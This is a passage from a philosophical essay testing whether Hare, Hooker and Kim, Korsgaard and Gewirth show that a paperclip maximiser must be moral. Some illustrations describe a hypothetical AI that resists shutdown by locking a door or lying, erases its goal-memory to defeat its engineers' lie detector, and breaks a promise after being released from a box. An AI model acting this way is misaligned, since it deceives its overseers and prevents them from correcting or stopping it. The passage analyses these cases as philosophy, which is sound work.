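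Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, objects to another step. In 1981 Hare claimed that anyone who knows another person's preferences must come to have the same preferences about what happens if they are in that person's place. Coetzee argues that these preferences are not really ours, so we could know about them without acting on them. The maximiser, for example, might predict exactly how hard people would fight for their lives, because that would help it to plan, but this knowledge wouldn't make it want them to survive.

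It is also unclear what we are imagining when we put ourselves in someone else's place. Hare thought it made sense to say "I might be Napoleon", but the philosopher Zeno Vendler warned against drawing conclusions about what a person is from how the word "I" works. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests it would be more sensible to speak of imagining what it was like to be Napoleon, which could give someone mixed feelings about Waterloo, but Hare's argument requires more than that. It is even harder to say what it would mean for the maximiser to be a person who doesn't care about paperclips, since caring about paperclips is nearly all there is to the maximiser.

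Allan Gibbard found the same difficulty with ideals that had led to the fanatic. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, which discusses a book by R. M. Hare's son, reports Gibbard's argument that the proof of utilitarianism fails if it has to cover ideals as well as other preferences. It also reports that R. M. Hare admitted he couldn't accommodate ideals in his theory. The difficulty extends to the maximiser because its only final goal is an ideal in Gibbard's sense.

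Even if Hare could answer all these critics, an agent could avoid his argument by not making moral judgements. Munzer notes that Hare accepted this. The creditor who says only "I will put A in prison" avoids it this way, and so does Yudkowsky's maximiser, which makes no judgement about what it ought to do. So Hooker and Kim can't rely on Hare. They need the stronger claim that anyone who acts for a reason is subject to the test, whether or not they use moral words.

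### Other agents' plans

Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle seems a more promising way to condemn the maximiser. An agent that takes metal from houses, hospitals and finally human bodies interferes with almost every plan that anyone has, and it knows this because it predicts people's reactions. It therefore violates the principle on either reading of its goal.

However, Hooker and Kim's argument for the principle doesn't work against an agent-neutral maximiser. The argument relies on the claim that if I override your plans, I endorse the defeat of my own. The maximiser overrides people because this leads to more paperclips. Suppose another agent overrides the maximiser for the same reason, perhaps by scrapping its factory to build a better one. If the other agent is right that this leads to more paperclips, the maximiser will endorse being overridden.

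This doesn't even count as interference under Hooker and Kim's own standards. The maximiser's plans are conditional, like those of their pedestrian, who planned to cross only if no cars were coming. It plans to run its factory only as long as nothing else would lead to more paperclips. So it violates the principle without the contradiction that was supposed to explain why violating it is irrational. To condemn the maximiser, Hooker and Kim would need another argument for respecting other people's plans.

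### A rival that wants staples

On the agent-relative reading, the maximiser can no longer count on others with the same maxim to help it. Suppose a second agent wants as many staples as possible, and a lorry is carrying enough wire for a million paperclips or two million staples. Both agents want all of it. Bostrom's agent of 2003 would compete for wire even with another agent that wanted to manufacture paperclips, because it wants to manufacture them itself.

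We can imagine a world in which every agent serves its own goal, so the maxim as a whole involves no contradiction in conception. But some ways of acting on it fail. If all agents stole wire whenever they could get away with it, lorries carrying wire would travel under guard and the maximiser could no longer steal it, like the thief in Hooker and Kim's department store example. Buying wire would still work if every agent did it, though the price might rise.

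Hare thought that moral reasons must be universal, so they can't refer to particular individuals. Coetzee discusses Hare's example of a British chancellor who defends a squeeze on the economy because it improves Great Britain's balance of payments. If the chancellor thinks this is a reason only because the country is Great Britain, the reason refers to an individual and isn't universal. It is universal if the chancellor allows that any chancellor could say the same about their own country. The maximiser's reason for taking the wire isn't universal if the maximiser claims that its own goal gives it a reason but that the rival staple-maker's goal doesn't. It can make the reason universal by saying that every agent has a reason to serve its own goal, but then it has to grant that the staple-maker also has a reason to take the wire, and perhaps to melt the maximiser down for more.

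Philosophers have discussed the same problem for egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines rational egoism as the view that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. Ethical egoism makes the same claim about what I *morally* ought to do. Critics argue that such views are inconsistent when they apply to everyone. If it is best for me to take the wire and best for you to stop me, then I ought to take it and you ought to stop me, so I seem to be recommending both my success and my failure.

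Jesse Kalin answered this charge with an example from chess. I may see that my opponent could put my king in check by moving a bishop, and agree that this is what they ought to do. It doesn't follow that I want them to do it, or that I should point it out. I can sit quietly and hope they miss it. In the same way, the paperclip maximiser can lock the lorry's doors while granting that the staple-maker has an excellent reason to seize it.

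Whether the charge succeeds depends on what "ought" means. On Hare's theory, if I say that my opponent ought to move the bishop, I accept the instruction "let them move it", so I can't sincerely say it while trying to prevent the move. When Kalin's egoist says that everyone ought to pursue their own interest, they mean only that each person has conclusive reasons to do so, not that it would be good if everyone did. This use seems closer to how people talk about chess, and about conflict in general. A prison guard, for example, can understand that any prisoner has reason to escape without wanting anyone to get out.

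Kalin needs only one case in which granting that someone has a reason to do something doesn't commit us to wanting them to succeed. Critics might object that chess is a special case, because the players have agreed to compete and a good game needs two people who are trying to win, while the two machines have no such agreement and the loser may be made into wire. The prison guard example avoids this objection because it doesn't involve a game.

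The dissertation *Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985) calls Kalin's defence of egoism the best to date but tries to refute it with ideas from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism*. It argues that egoistic reasoning lacks objectivity and so fails to meet Kalin's own criteria. Nagel argued that I should be able to make the same judgement about myself when I think of myself as just one person among others, and that the judgement should still move me to act. From that standpoint, the maximiser sees two machines and one load of wire. If a machine's having a goal is a reason to help it, that reason applies to both machines, and the maximiser has no basis for preferring itself.

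That conclusion follows only if reasons must still motivate us when we take the impersonal standpoint, which Kalin's example gives us reason to doubt. Nagel himself later accepted that some reasons are agent-relative. So the maximiser has to endorse its own defeat if, as Hooker and Kim believe, choosing for myself means choosing for everyone, but not if universality requires only that I grant others the reasons I claim for myself.

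The maximiser could also return to the agent-neutral reading and deny that the staple-maker has any reason to make staples, since staples don't add to the number of paperclips. A Kantian will ask why paperclips provide a reason and staples don't. If the maximiser replies that it happens to want paperclips, the staple-maker can say the same about staples, and this returns the maximiser to the agent-relative reading. If it replies that paperclips are valuable in themselves, it makes a claim that others can challenge. Yudkowsky's maximiser would give neither reply, because it doesn't try to justify its goal. A Kantian may take this as evidence that it has no reasons, but that is a different objection from saying that its reasons contradict themselves.

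### Paperclips for me, magnets for everyone else

An agent might also prefer that it makes paperclips while all other agents make magnets. Opponents of Kant have used this preference to argue that what I want to do can differ from what I want others to do. Decision theory allows such a preference, since the agent's utility function could be the number of paperclips it makes plus the number of magnets everyone else makes. But if everyone adopts the maxim "I will make paperclips", there will be no magnets, and the agent will get only one of the two things it wanted.

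Kantians can agree that preferences work like this. In their view, the categorical imperative requires me to act on reasons, which apply equally to all reasoners. It doesn't tell everyone to do whatever I want done. They compare reasons for acting with evidence. If you and I have the same evidence that it is raining, I can't coherently think it gives me a reason to believe this but gives you none. Likewise, if I take myself to have a reason to make paperclips that doesn't depend on my preferences, I must think everyone else has it too.

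The comparison only works if the reason doesn't refer to preferences. A Humean will say that all reasons for acting refer to preferences, and that this is how such reasons differ from evidence. Two people with the same evidence about the weather are trying to find out the same fact, while two agents with different goals are trying to bring about different outcomes. The Kantian needs a separate argument that some reasons for acting don't depend on what the agent wants.

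Even without such an argument, the magnet example doesn't clearly produce a contradiction. Suppose an agent, Clippy, has the goal that Clippy makes paperclips and everyone else makes magnets. If everybody adopted this goal, the others would make magnets and leave Clippy its wire, as Clippy wants. Hare would object that the goal names an individual. But Clippy could avoid naming anyone by saying that whoever has the best wire-bending machine should make paperclips and the rest should make magnets. As with lying, the verdict depends on which description of the maxim we test. The new description would be honest only if Clippy would switch to magnets when someone else acquired a better machine.

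### Superrationality and bargains

Some agents do have a selfish reason to ask what would happen if others chose as they do. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser must each decide whether to share a stock of metal or try to seize it. If both share, each makes 600 boxes of its product. If both try to seize the metal, they damage it in the fight and make 300 boxes each. If only one tries, it makes 900 and the other makes none. Each maximiser makes more by trying to seize the metal, whatever the other does. But if both reason this way, they make 300 boxes each instead of 600.

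Superrationality, the writer Douglas Hofstadter's term, offers a way out when the two agents reason alike. If both run the same decision procedure on the same problem, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 600 boxes each and 300 each. The maximiser should therefore share. It can also do so when it is less than certain that the rival reasons as it does. If the rival will make the same choice with probability p, then

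sharing yields 600p on average

seizing yields 300p + 900(1 − p) = 900 − 600p

Sharing is better if p is above 0.75. The maximiser shares because that leads to more paperclips, so it doesn't need to care about the staple-maker or think of sharing as fair.

The resemblance to Kant is limited. Kant's test asks what would happen if everyone adopted my maxim, even if nobody else will. The superrational agent considers only those whose choices are linked to its own. If the maximiser is dealing with a rock that has "share" written on it, it will seize the metal, because the rock will read "share" whatever the maximiser does. It will treat people who would cooperate with it unconditionally in the same way.

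Superrationality gives no general protection to weaker parties. Suppose a woman has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box, and it offers her half the universe in return for letting it out. She can't tell from its program whether it will keep its word, but she puts the chance at 50 per cent. A quarter of the universe on average sounds better than what she expects from the next AI that somebody builds, so she opens the box. But she would have opened it even if the maximiser was going to break its promise. The maximiser therefore gains nothing by keeping its promise, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it.

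For the bargain to work, she would have to understand the maximiser well enough to release it if, and only if, it would keep its side. The maximiser would have some reason to make its mind easy to read, but more reason to hide its intentions while seeming easy to read. Someone who could see through this deception would probably also know how to build an AI that helped people without any bargain.

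The maximiser might still leave her one star system in case she had checked properly after all, since that is only about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources it could reach. To refuse even that, it would have to be about as sure that she hadn't checked properly as we are that a fair coin won't land heads 80 times in a row. A superintelligence that could study how she made her decision might well be that sure.

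Maximisers of similar strength can do better by bargaining than by fighting. Suppose the paperclip and staple maximisers are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 40 per cent of the available metal. Each can expect 0.5 × 60 = 30 per cent of the metal by fighting, so both prefer an even split, which gives them 50 per cent each. The paperclip maximiser couldn't make such a deal with an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible, because any outcome that was better for one would be worse for the other.

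David Gauthier bases a moral theory on choices of this kind. He treats moral principles as part of the theory of rational choice, so rational actors use them to solve certain problems they face. The theory suits maximisers, because they can keep an agreement without caring about each other, but each side's share may depend on its power. If the paperclip maximiser were 99 per cent likely to win a war that destroyed 1 per cent of the metal, it could expect about 98 per cent of the metal by fighting, and would refuse any deal that gave it less. An agent that had to choose the rules before learning whether it would be strong or weak might well choose to protect the weak, but the maximiser already knows that it is strong. What it would offer humanity therefore depends on how much damage people could still do to its factories.

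## Must an agent follow universal laws in order to be one agent?

The tests proposed by Hare and by Hooker and Kim both involve other agents, who share the maximiser's reason or suffer from what it does. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts with one agent and its own choices. She argues in four steps that an agent which doesn't choose by universal laws is only a collection of impulses, so even a maximiser alone in the universe would have to will such laws in order to act.

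1. An action comes from the agent as a whole, not from an impulse at work inside it.
2. If an agent wills something for one occasion only, nothing distinguishes the agent from the impulse it acts on.
3. So to will anything is to will a law, which covers every relevantly similar occasion.
4. The law must cover all rational beings, and the reasons it gives must count for all of them.

Korsgaard uses "categorical imperative" only for the requirement to will laws. Her "moral law" is more demanding, since it requires that every rational being be able to follow our maxims at the same time, as part of "a workable cooperative system". An agent might therefore obey the categorical imperative, in this narrow sense, without obeying the moral law.

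Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Her example is building a house. A house is for shelter, so a builder who leaves out the roof has failed by the standard of their own activity. She thinks actions have standards of this kind too. We can give up building houses but not acting, since choosing not to act is also an action. David Enoch has asked why an agent should care whether it counts as an agent, but his question matters here only if the maximiser fails the standard.

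### Acting as a whole

Korsgaard takes the comparison between a person and a city from Plato's *Republic*. Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011) illustrates it with Canada. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, that is one person's opinion, but if the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister the role of speaking for the country. Similarly, a craving that sends my hand to the biscuit tin is something happening in me, whereas I have acted if I notice the craving, think about it and decide to eat a biscuit.

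Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, calls this the Constitutional Model of the soul. She contrasts it with the Combat Model, her name for Hume's view that reason and passion are independent forces struggling for control. In the Constitutional Model, an inclination proposes an action, and reason decides whether to adopt the proposal.

To see why Korsgaard thinks this requires a law, suppose I want both to finish some work this evening and to go swimming, and I go swimming. If this was my choice, and not just the effect of my stronger urge, something about me must have favoured it, such as a principle that exercise comes before work that can wait. That principle would also favour swimming on similar evenings.

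Now suppose I try to will the swim for a reason that applies only to this evening. I can't say that I'm someone who puts exercise first, because that would apply to other evenings too. I can say only that I'm the one acting on this urge now, which tells us nothing about me. Korsgaard concludes that someone who willed like this would be "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses". Nobody would be left to do the willing, so particularistic willing is impossible.

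These laws can be detailed and open to revision. If I have promised to meet a friend at the pool and find an injured stranger on the way, I will break the promise, but I will accept that anyone in my position may break such a promise in an emergency. Korsgaard calls a principle "provisionally universal" when we are ready to correct it in this way.

### The maximiser's one principle

When the paperclip maximiser wills an action, it wills it for every relevantly similar occasion. Suppose it can either repair a wire press, which would lead to 3,000 more paperclips, or buy ore, which would lead to 2,000. It repairs the press, and it would do so again whenever the figures were the same. Its rule, to do whatever leads to the most paperclips, also covers situations it has never met, and new information changes its estimates but not the rule.

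A single-minded maximiser is in one way better unified than most people, because it has only one final goal and doesn't need to combine several ends into one coherent life. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) points out that Korsgaard's account doesn't explain how to combine them. The hypothetical imperative requires us only to take the means to our ends, and the categorical imperative only excludes impermissible maxims.

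A Kantian might object that engineers gave the maximiser its principle, whereas Korsgaard's agents give themselves their laws. But Korsgaard accepts that nobody chooses the family or culture they are born into, and says we make such identities our own by endorsing them when we act. The maximiser arguably endorses its goal in every choice it makes.

In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea argues that giving laws to oneself is puzzling even for human beings. If an earlier standard settles which law I should adopt, my adopting it seems redundant, and if none does, my choice is arbitrary. Korsgaard replies that every lawgiver must at least value its own rational agency. O'Shea answers that this doesn't help us choose among the many identities that morality permits, such as being a student of German or a fan of hip-hop. On O'Shea's account, much of what Korsgaard's human agents endorse is therefore arbitrary,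 as the maximiser's devotion to paperclips may be.

It is less clear that the maximiser reflects in the way that, on Korsgaard's view, separates people from other animals. It can examine its goal and predict what would happen if the goal changed, but it judges the change only by whether it would lead to more paperclips, which means judging the goal by that same goal. If Korsgaard doesn't count this as reflection, the maximiser is more like a very clever animal than a person. Her argument then doesn't apply to it, because that argument is about creatures that need a principle to reunite them after reflection has divided them. Korsgaard allows that animals are agents of a kind, so the maximiser could be one too.

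### Willing something just this once

Garnett doubts that particularistic willing is impossible. In an example he takes from Harry Frankfurt, a mother has concluded that she has good reasons to give up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she can't do it. She still accepts the reasons, but she sides with her desire to keep this child. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it herself with another child in a similar situation. It would be strange to say that she hasn't acted, since the choice seems to express who she is.

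Korsgaard might reply that the mother can't even identify her desire without thinking of it as a desire of some general type, such as a desire to keep one's child. Garnett accepts that the mother thinks of it this way, but denies that she must therefore care about other desires of that type. A toddler who wants his blanket knows that it is a blanket, but he wants only that blanket, not an identical one.

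The maximiser always follows a rule, so it doesn't need this exception, but Garnett's other objection is more relevant to it. Korsgaard treats a principle of choice as part of the agent and a desire as something the agent can stand back from. Garnett objects that people can also identify with a standing desire about which of their desires to act on. If they can stand back from that desire and see it as one more force inside them, they can do the same with a principle. In practice we stop reflecting when we have to act, and we act on whatever we haven't yet stood back from. Korsgaard has suggested that reflection ends with principles that are part of what it is to act. Garnett replies that Korsgaard can't assume this, because her argument is supposed to prove it.

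If Garnett is right, the difference between following a law and having a steady, general desire may not matter. For the maximiser, the two seem to be the same, because its principle is its desire for paperclips stated as a rule.

Other critics object that Korsgaard makes desires so alien to reason that it is hard to see how they could matter to our deliberation. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, finds an answer in Kant. Desires arise outside reason, but every rational being with needs has its own happiness as an end, which consists in satisfying its desires in some orderly way. My wish to swim matters to me because satisfying it, like satisfying my other wishes, could be part of my happiness.

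The maximiser's desire for paperclips is instead the end against which the agent measures everything else, rather than a candidate for a place in some larger end. In Pendlebury's scheme, it corresponds to happiness as a whole and not to any single desire. This makes it hard to dismiss as a passing impulse that has taken control of the agent.

### The tyrannical soul

If every action follows a universal law, it is unclear how anyone can act badly. Hooker and Kim accept that wrongdoing isn't action. Korsgaard says that it is defective action, just as a house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house. Her view requires something that comes in degrees, and Garnett notes that willing universally seems to be all or nothing. Korsgaard therefore turns to how well an agent's principle unifies the agent.

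Here she uses Plato's ranking of souls, from best to worst. The aristocratic soul follows justice, the timocratic soul follows honour, the oligarchic soul follows prudence, the democratic soul follows whatever it happens to want most, and the tyrannical soul follows an obsession.

Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting book in a shop window, and on his way to look at it meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home. He has hardly had a walk, hasn't looked at the book or drunk the beer, and is in too much pain to study.

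The tyrant, by contrast, lets nothing distract him. Scholars disagree about what rules him in Plato's text. Johnstone, in *Tyrannized Souls*, rejects three common answers (his lawless appetites, sexual desire and a lust for power) and argues that a single, persistent and powerful desire rules his soul. This would fairly describe the maximiser too, with paperclips as the object of the desire.

Surprisingly, Korsgaard ranks the tyrant below Jeremy, who achieves so little. Her explanation depends on Kant's political philosophy. She says that when one part of a state or a person rules the rest, the unity is "merely apparent", and that true unity requires a constitution under which the whole governs itself.

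She imagines a hundred people who want to form a state. If all of them want Solomon to make the decisions, his authority is as legitimate as a majority vote would be. But suppose 98 want to vote and two want Solomon in charge. Neither side may impose its method, because they disagree about whether the majority should rule in the first place. Kant's solution is a republic, in which laws and separate offices govern rather than any person or group.

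A human obsession resembles the case in which Solomon takes over with one supporter. Someone addicted to gambling may organise their whole life around it, even though they also love their children and want to keep their job. The addiction determines what they do, but only by overriding other things they care about. We can see why Korsgaard would say this order is imposed on the person rather than their own.

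The maximiser seems more like the hundred people who all want Solomon to rule. It has no other final goal for its ruling goal to suppress, which is also why Rawls's remark about disfiguring the self didn't fit it. Kant would still call the state despotic if Solomon ran every branch of government himself. But Korsgaard says direct rule is dangerous because we can't assume everyone agrees, and new generations may not. The maximiser has no dissenting desires, and it does its best to prevent new ones from arising.

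A better Kantian complaint is that the maximiser has no separate stage for testing its proposals. In Korsgaard's account of deliberation, a free agent's inclination gives it a proposal to do some act for the sake of some end, and the agent then asks whether it could will that maxim as a universal law. If the maximiser notices that melting down a bridge would yield ten million paperclips, it checks whether another plan would yield more and, if not, melts the bridge, so its desire for paperclips is both the source of the proposal and the basis for approving it.

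A Kantian agent gives the tasks of proposing and approving actions to different parts of itself, while the maximiser uses one standard for both. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the maximiser isn't unified. Garnett warns that something can be unified in one sense and not in another. Republican constitutions deliberately separate the powers of government, and this isn't considered a defect. An agent may likewise be better for dividing the two tasks, but in an obvious sense the maximiser is more unified.

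Korsgaard also says people with the lesser constitutions stop being unified agents in some circumstances, whereas the just person has universal principles and can follow them whatever happens. Garnett replies that the others have universal principles too. The timocrat can always do what is honourable, and Jeremy can always do what he most wants. The tyrant is even more firmly committed to a particular goal than the just person, who will break a promise if the survival of the world depends on it.

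Being just doesn't prevent an evening like Jeremy's either. Garnett supposes that the book is a rare edition Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and that Jeremy is in love with the friend who invites him for a beer. Each change of plan is then sensible, but the headache still ruins all his plans.

The maximiser comes closest to being incoherent when someone offers it a gamble with infinite expected value, such as the St Petersburg game. A bounded utility function prevents this but does not make the agent more just.

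Garnett thinks Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. In a thin sense, an agent is unified if it has any principle that lets it act as a whole, and her argument against particularistic willing is meant to show that every agent needs this. The tyrant lacks unity only in some richer sense, and Korsgaard would need a new argument to show that agents must have that too. Until she provides one, the richer kind of unity could be like cleverness or agility, which an agent can lack and still be fully an agent.

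### Well-organised evil

Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's theory can't adequately account for evil actions or evil people. He holds that a theory meant to cover all action must account for any morally important kind of action. He concludes that if self-constitution is the key to agency, we have to give up the Platonic and Kantian parts of her account.

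If bad actions are bad because they fail to unify the agent, the worst people should be the least unified, and their actions should be the least their own. But we often think the opposite about people who plan an atrocity carefully and carry it out without hesitation. We blame them more than someone who does harm in a moment of confusion, because their actions seem fully their own.

Pauer-Studer (2017) makes a related objection in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, and adds that Korsgaard's explanation of evil conflicts with her defence of morality. Korsgaard explains evil by saying that a bad agent has adopted the wrong law, but she defends morality by saying that the categorical imperative is the law of any free will. Her explanation of evil requires that a free agent can have a different law as its basic principle, and in that case freedom alone doesn't commit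 the agent to morality.

Timothy Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, offers a partial defence based on history. Fictional villains such as Richard III and Vito Corleone are dynamic and effective, but real villains are often neither. Hitler, at least in his later years, stayed in bed until ten, ranted at his generals all morning and slept in the afternoon. Himmler preferred designing uniforms and medals to running an army. Chappell thinks the great tragedies of history mostly happen when efficient, honest people do what wicked, ineffectual people tell them to do.

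This may be true of dictators, although Chappell admits that Hitler was perhaps more effective in the 1930s. But it shows at most that wickedness and effectiveness rarely go together in human beings. Constitutivists need the stronger claim that the two can't go together, and the maximiser is by definition a competent planner.

Kant himself may not have thought of bad people as disorganised. On Pendlebury's reading, good and bad agents both choose ends that fit together into a life they would be happy with. Only the good agent also requires each end to conform to the moral law. So a bad agent can have an orderly life guided by a general principle. Their fault is that they ignore the law, which isn't obviously a failure of unity.

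Pauer-Studer proposes giving up the claim that morality is part of acting as such. She compares morality to chess. A player who moves a pawn sideways by mistake has broken a rule but is still playing. A player who keeps doing this is no longer playing chess, though they are still moving pieces. Similarly, someone who occasionally wrongs others is still a moral agent, but someone who rejects the basic rules of morality risks no longer being one.

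This account fits the maximiser well, since it is an agent but not a moral agent, never having taken part in the practice of morality. Pauer-Studer thinks we all have reason to join the practice, because otherwise we would be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary wills and would lose our dignity. She doesn't mean this merely as a reason of self-protection, but self-protection is the only part of it that could move the maximiser, and only if the maximiser were weak enough to need protecting. It has no interest in dignity, and it would let others use it as a mere instrument if that led to more paperclips.

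### Can a unified agent maximise?

The maximiser also resembles a consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes. The main difference is that the consequentialist wants to maximise something valuable, such as happiness. Korsgaard rejects consequentialism, and if her account of agency ruled it out, it might rule out the maximiser too. Cummiskey accepts her whole account for the sake of argument and asks what in it prevents a unified agent from being a consequentialist.

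The categorical imperative in Korsgaard's narrow sense doesn't rule out consequentialism, because it forbids only particularistic willing, and a consequentialist applies the same principle every time. Everyone following that principle wouldn't defeat the consequentialist's purpose either, since it would promote the good even more. The previous section reached the same result about a world full of agents that want paperclips to exist.

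Korsgaard objects that the greatest overall good is a substantive end, one with a particular content, whereas the basic principles of reason must be formal. Cummiskey replies that a consequentialist need not start from such an end, because correct moral reasoning might itself lead to ends that everyone must have. Kant thought there were two such ends, our own perfection and the happiness of others, and Cummiskey sees nothing so far that rules out promoting them as effectively as possible.

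This reply defends maximising in general, but not maximising paperclips. Nobody has suggested that correct moral reasoning would lead an agent to want as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser starts with that end. If its principle must be derived from the form of practical reason, it fails, though Cummiskey's consequentialist might succeed. The maximiser would then lack a moral justification for its goal, which is different from failing to be one agent.

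Korsgaard also argues that I can't put usefulness before truth in my own thinking. Suppose I decide to believe whatever is most useful for me to believe. To follow this policy, I first have to find out which beliefs are useful, and for that I need the truth, not another useful belief. Korsgaard concludes that "the principle of utility is a tyranny" and can't hold a person together. She adds that it is unsuitable between people too, since there is no reason to treat others differently from oneself in this respect.

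Cummiskey answers by distinguishing what makes an action right from how an agent should decide what to do. Consequentialists may have to seek the truth when they deliberate, but their reason is that doing so has the best results. Similarly, the maximiser has a reason to seek the truth because it usually needs accurate beliefs to make more paperclips. If its engineers were about to question it with a perfect lie detector, it might erase its memory of its goal and arrange for the memory to return later. It would need a true belief about what this plan would achieve in order to choose it, but the plan isn't contradictory.

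### From my future choices to everyone's

So far the laws have applied only to one agent's choices over time. To reach the moral law, Korsgaard has to show that they cover all rational beings and that reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons have force for others too. She explains why it isn't enough for the laws to cover everyone. Suppose you and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you for it. If I universalise, I must grant that you have a reason to shoot me. I can then conclude that we are at war and I had better shoot first.

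Reasons of this kind are private. Korsgaard compares them to toothbrushes, which are much alike, although we each need our own. In the dispute with the staple-maker over wire, for example, the maximiser can accept that reasons apply to all agents but refuse to treat its rival's reasons as reasons for itself.

In arguing that reasons must be public, Korsgaard returns to the unity of a single agent. She uses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a contract now to give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Korsgaard says that he treats his future reasons "as tools and obstacles", and so is at war with himself. To be one agent over time, he has to give weight at each age to the reasons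 he has at other ages.

Garnett replies that even a virtuous person might have to act against their future self, for example if they had good evidence that they were about to lose their moral sense. Korsgaard would say that such a person expects to become irrational, while the nobleman only expects to have different values. But Garnett describes another nobleman, who thinks every nobleman has a duty to give his inheritance to his own serfs. This reason is private, since he need not care what other noblemen do. He can still judge that his older self will be irrational if he keeps the estates. So an agent can hold its future self to a standard without treating reasons as public.

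The maximiser would treat a future wish for staples only as an obstacle, as Parfit's nobleman treats his future conservatism. But the nobleman expects his values to change in the ordinary course of his life, whereas the maximiser's present and future selves will want exactly the same thing if nobody interferes. Its constant goal already gives it the unity over time that public reasons were supposed to provide, so it doesn't need to share reasons with anyone else.

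Korsgaard says that public reasons are roughly what other philosophers call agent-neutral ones. The maximiser's reasons resemble these in one respect, because "that there be paperclips" is the same goal for everyone who holds it. But if reasons are public, ours must also count for the maximiser, and they don't, because when people object that they need the steel in a bridge, it considers only whether they can stop it.

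Pauer-Studer notes that my reasons can also be "public" in a weaker sense, if I can explain them to others, even others who could never approve of them. The maximiser could explain why it wants the steel, we could explain why we want to keep the bridge, and each side would understand the other. The moral law requires more than this, namely principles that everyone could accept together. Pauer-Studer argues that Korsgaard can't derive such principles from the will of each agent taken separately. At most she gets many agents who each make laws for themselves, not a community that makes laws in common.

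In a more recent essay, *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which a principle can be universal. It has permissible universality if it could be a law for all rational beings, and necessary universality if it must be. For example, if I have to say something and lying is impermissible, I must tell the truth.

Making paperclips could be universally permissible, since we can imagine everyone doing it. A Kantian agent could therefore spend its whole life making paperclips, as long as it stopped whenever this required something impermissible. The maximiser wouldn't stop, and on this view it is objectionable because it doesn't accept any law as a limit on its pursuit of paperclips.

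Korsgaard has another argument for valuing other people, which starts from the value of what we choose. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) sets out this argument and defends a modified version. If I regard my action as rational, I must regard my end as good. My end is good because I, a rational being, have chosen it, so I must value my own power of rational choice. Others have the same power, so I must value it in them too.

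Erkan discusses several objections to this argument. Andrea Sangiovanni says that it leaves open why rationality is valuable, because what we commit ourselves to when we value things is different from what makes them good. Paul Guyer argues that we can't derive an objective value from a commitment at all. Even if Erkan's version answers these objections, the maximiser can reject the argument's first step, because it pursues paperclips without believing that they are good. It does value its own power of choice, but only as a means, and would give it up if a machine that couldn't choose would make more paperclips. If it valued our power of choice in the same way, it would keep us only while we were useful to it.

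## Does acting for purposes commit every agent to the rights of others?

A maximiser can grant that people have a reason to keep the steel in their bridges and still take it. If it granted that they had a right to the steel, it would be accepting that it ought to leave the bridges alone. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that every agent must claim certain rights for itself, simply because it acts for purposes, and must then grant the same rights to all other agents. The argument doesn't assume that the agent cares about morality or about anyone else. Each agent has to reason as follows:

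1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or any other purpose, so I must have them.
4. So I have a right to freedom and well-being, and others ought not to interfere with them.
5. What gives me this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has the same right.

"Good" in line 2 means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who in this sense regards breaking into people's homes as good. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life and health; protection from things that reduce one's ability to act, such as theft and broken promises; and things that increase that ability, such as education and income.

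Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to act "in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" as well as its own. Recipients are those the action affects, and generic rights are rights to freedom and well-being. The principle also requires an agent to help people who can't secure freedom and well-being for themselves, if it can do so without a comparable loss to itself. A powerful machine that accepted the principle would therefore have to help us in such cases, as well as refrain from interfering with us.

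Each line of Gewirth's argument states what an agent must accept from its own point of view. Gewirth called such claims "dialectically necessary", and he didn't try to derive rights directly from facts about agents. For the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most thorough defender, an agent can reject a dialectically necessary claim only by misunderstanding what it is to be an agent. The argument would prove that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights, not that they have them. That would still be enough to show that a maximiser that ignores our rights is mistaken from its own point of view.

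### Where the maximiser can refuse

Someone might object that a paperclip maximiser can't get past line 1 of the argument, because its engineers chose its goal or because its pursuit of paperclips seems like a compulsive obsession, which Gewirth counted as a loss of freedom. Korsgaard's tyrannical soul raises a similar worry. But if the objection is right, the maximiser isn't an agent in Gewirth's sense, and the argument wouldn't commit it to anything.

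The maximiser can accept line 2 more easily than the Kantian claim that its goal is objectively good, because it treats more paperclips as worth achieving. It can also accept a version of line 3, because it needs electricity, metal and working processors to make paperclips.

Line 4 is the step the maximiser can reject. Suppose a technician is about to cut its power, which would mean a billion fewer paperclips. The maximiser wants the technician to stop, and will lock the door or lie if that works. It can do this without having any view on whether the technician *ought* to stop.

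Gewirth tried to prove line 4 by contradiction. Suppose I accept that I must have freedom and well-being but deny that I have a right to them. Then it isn't true that others ought to leave them alone, so others may take them away. It is therefore permissible for me not to have them, which contradicts my claim that I must.

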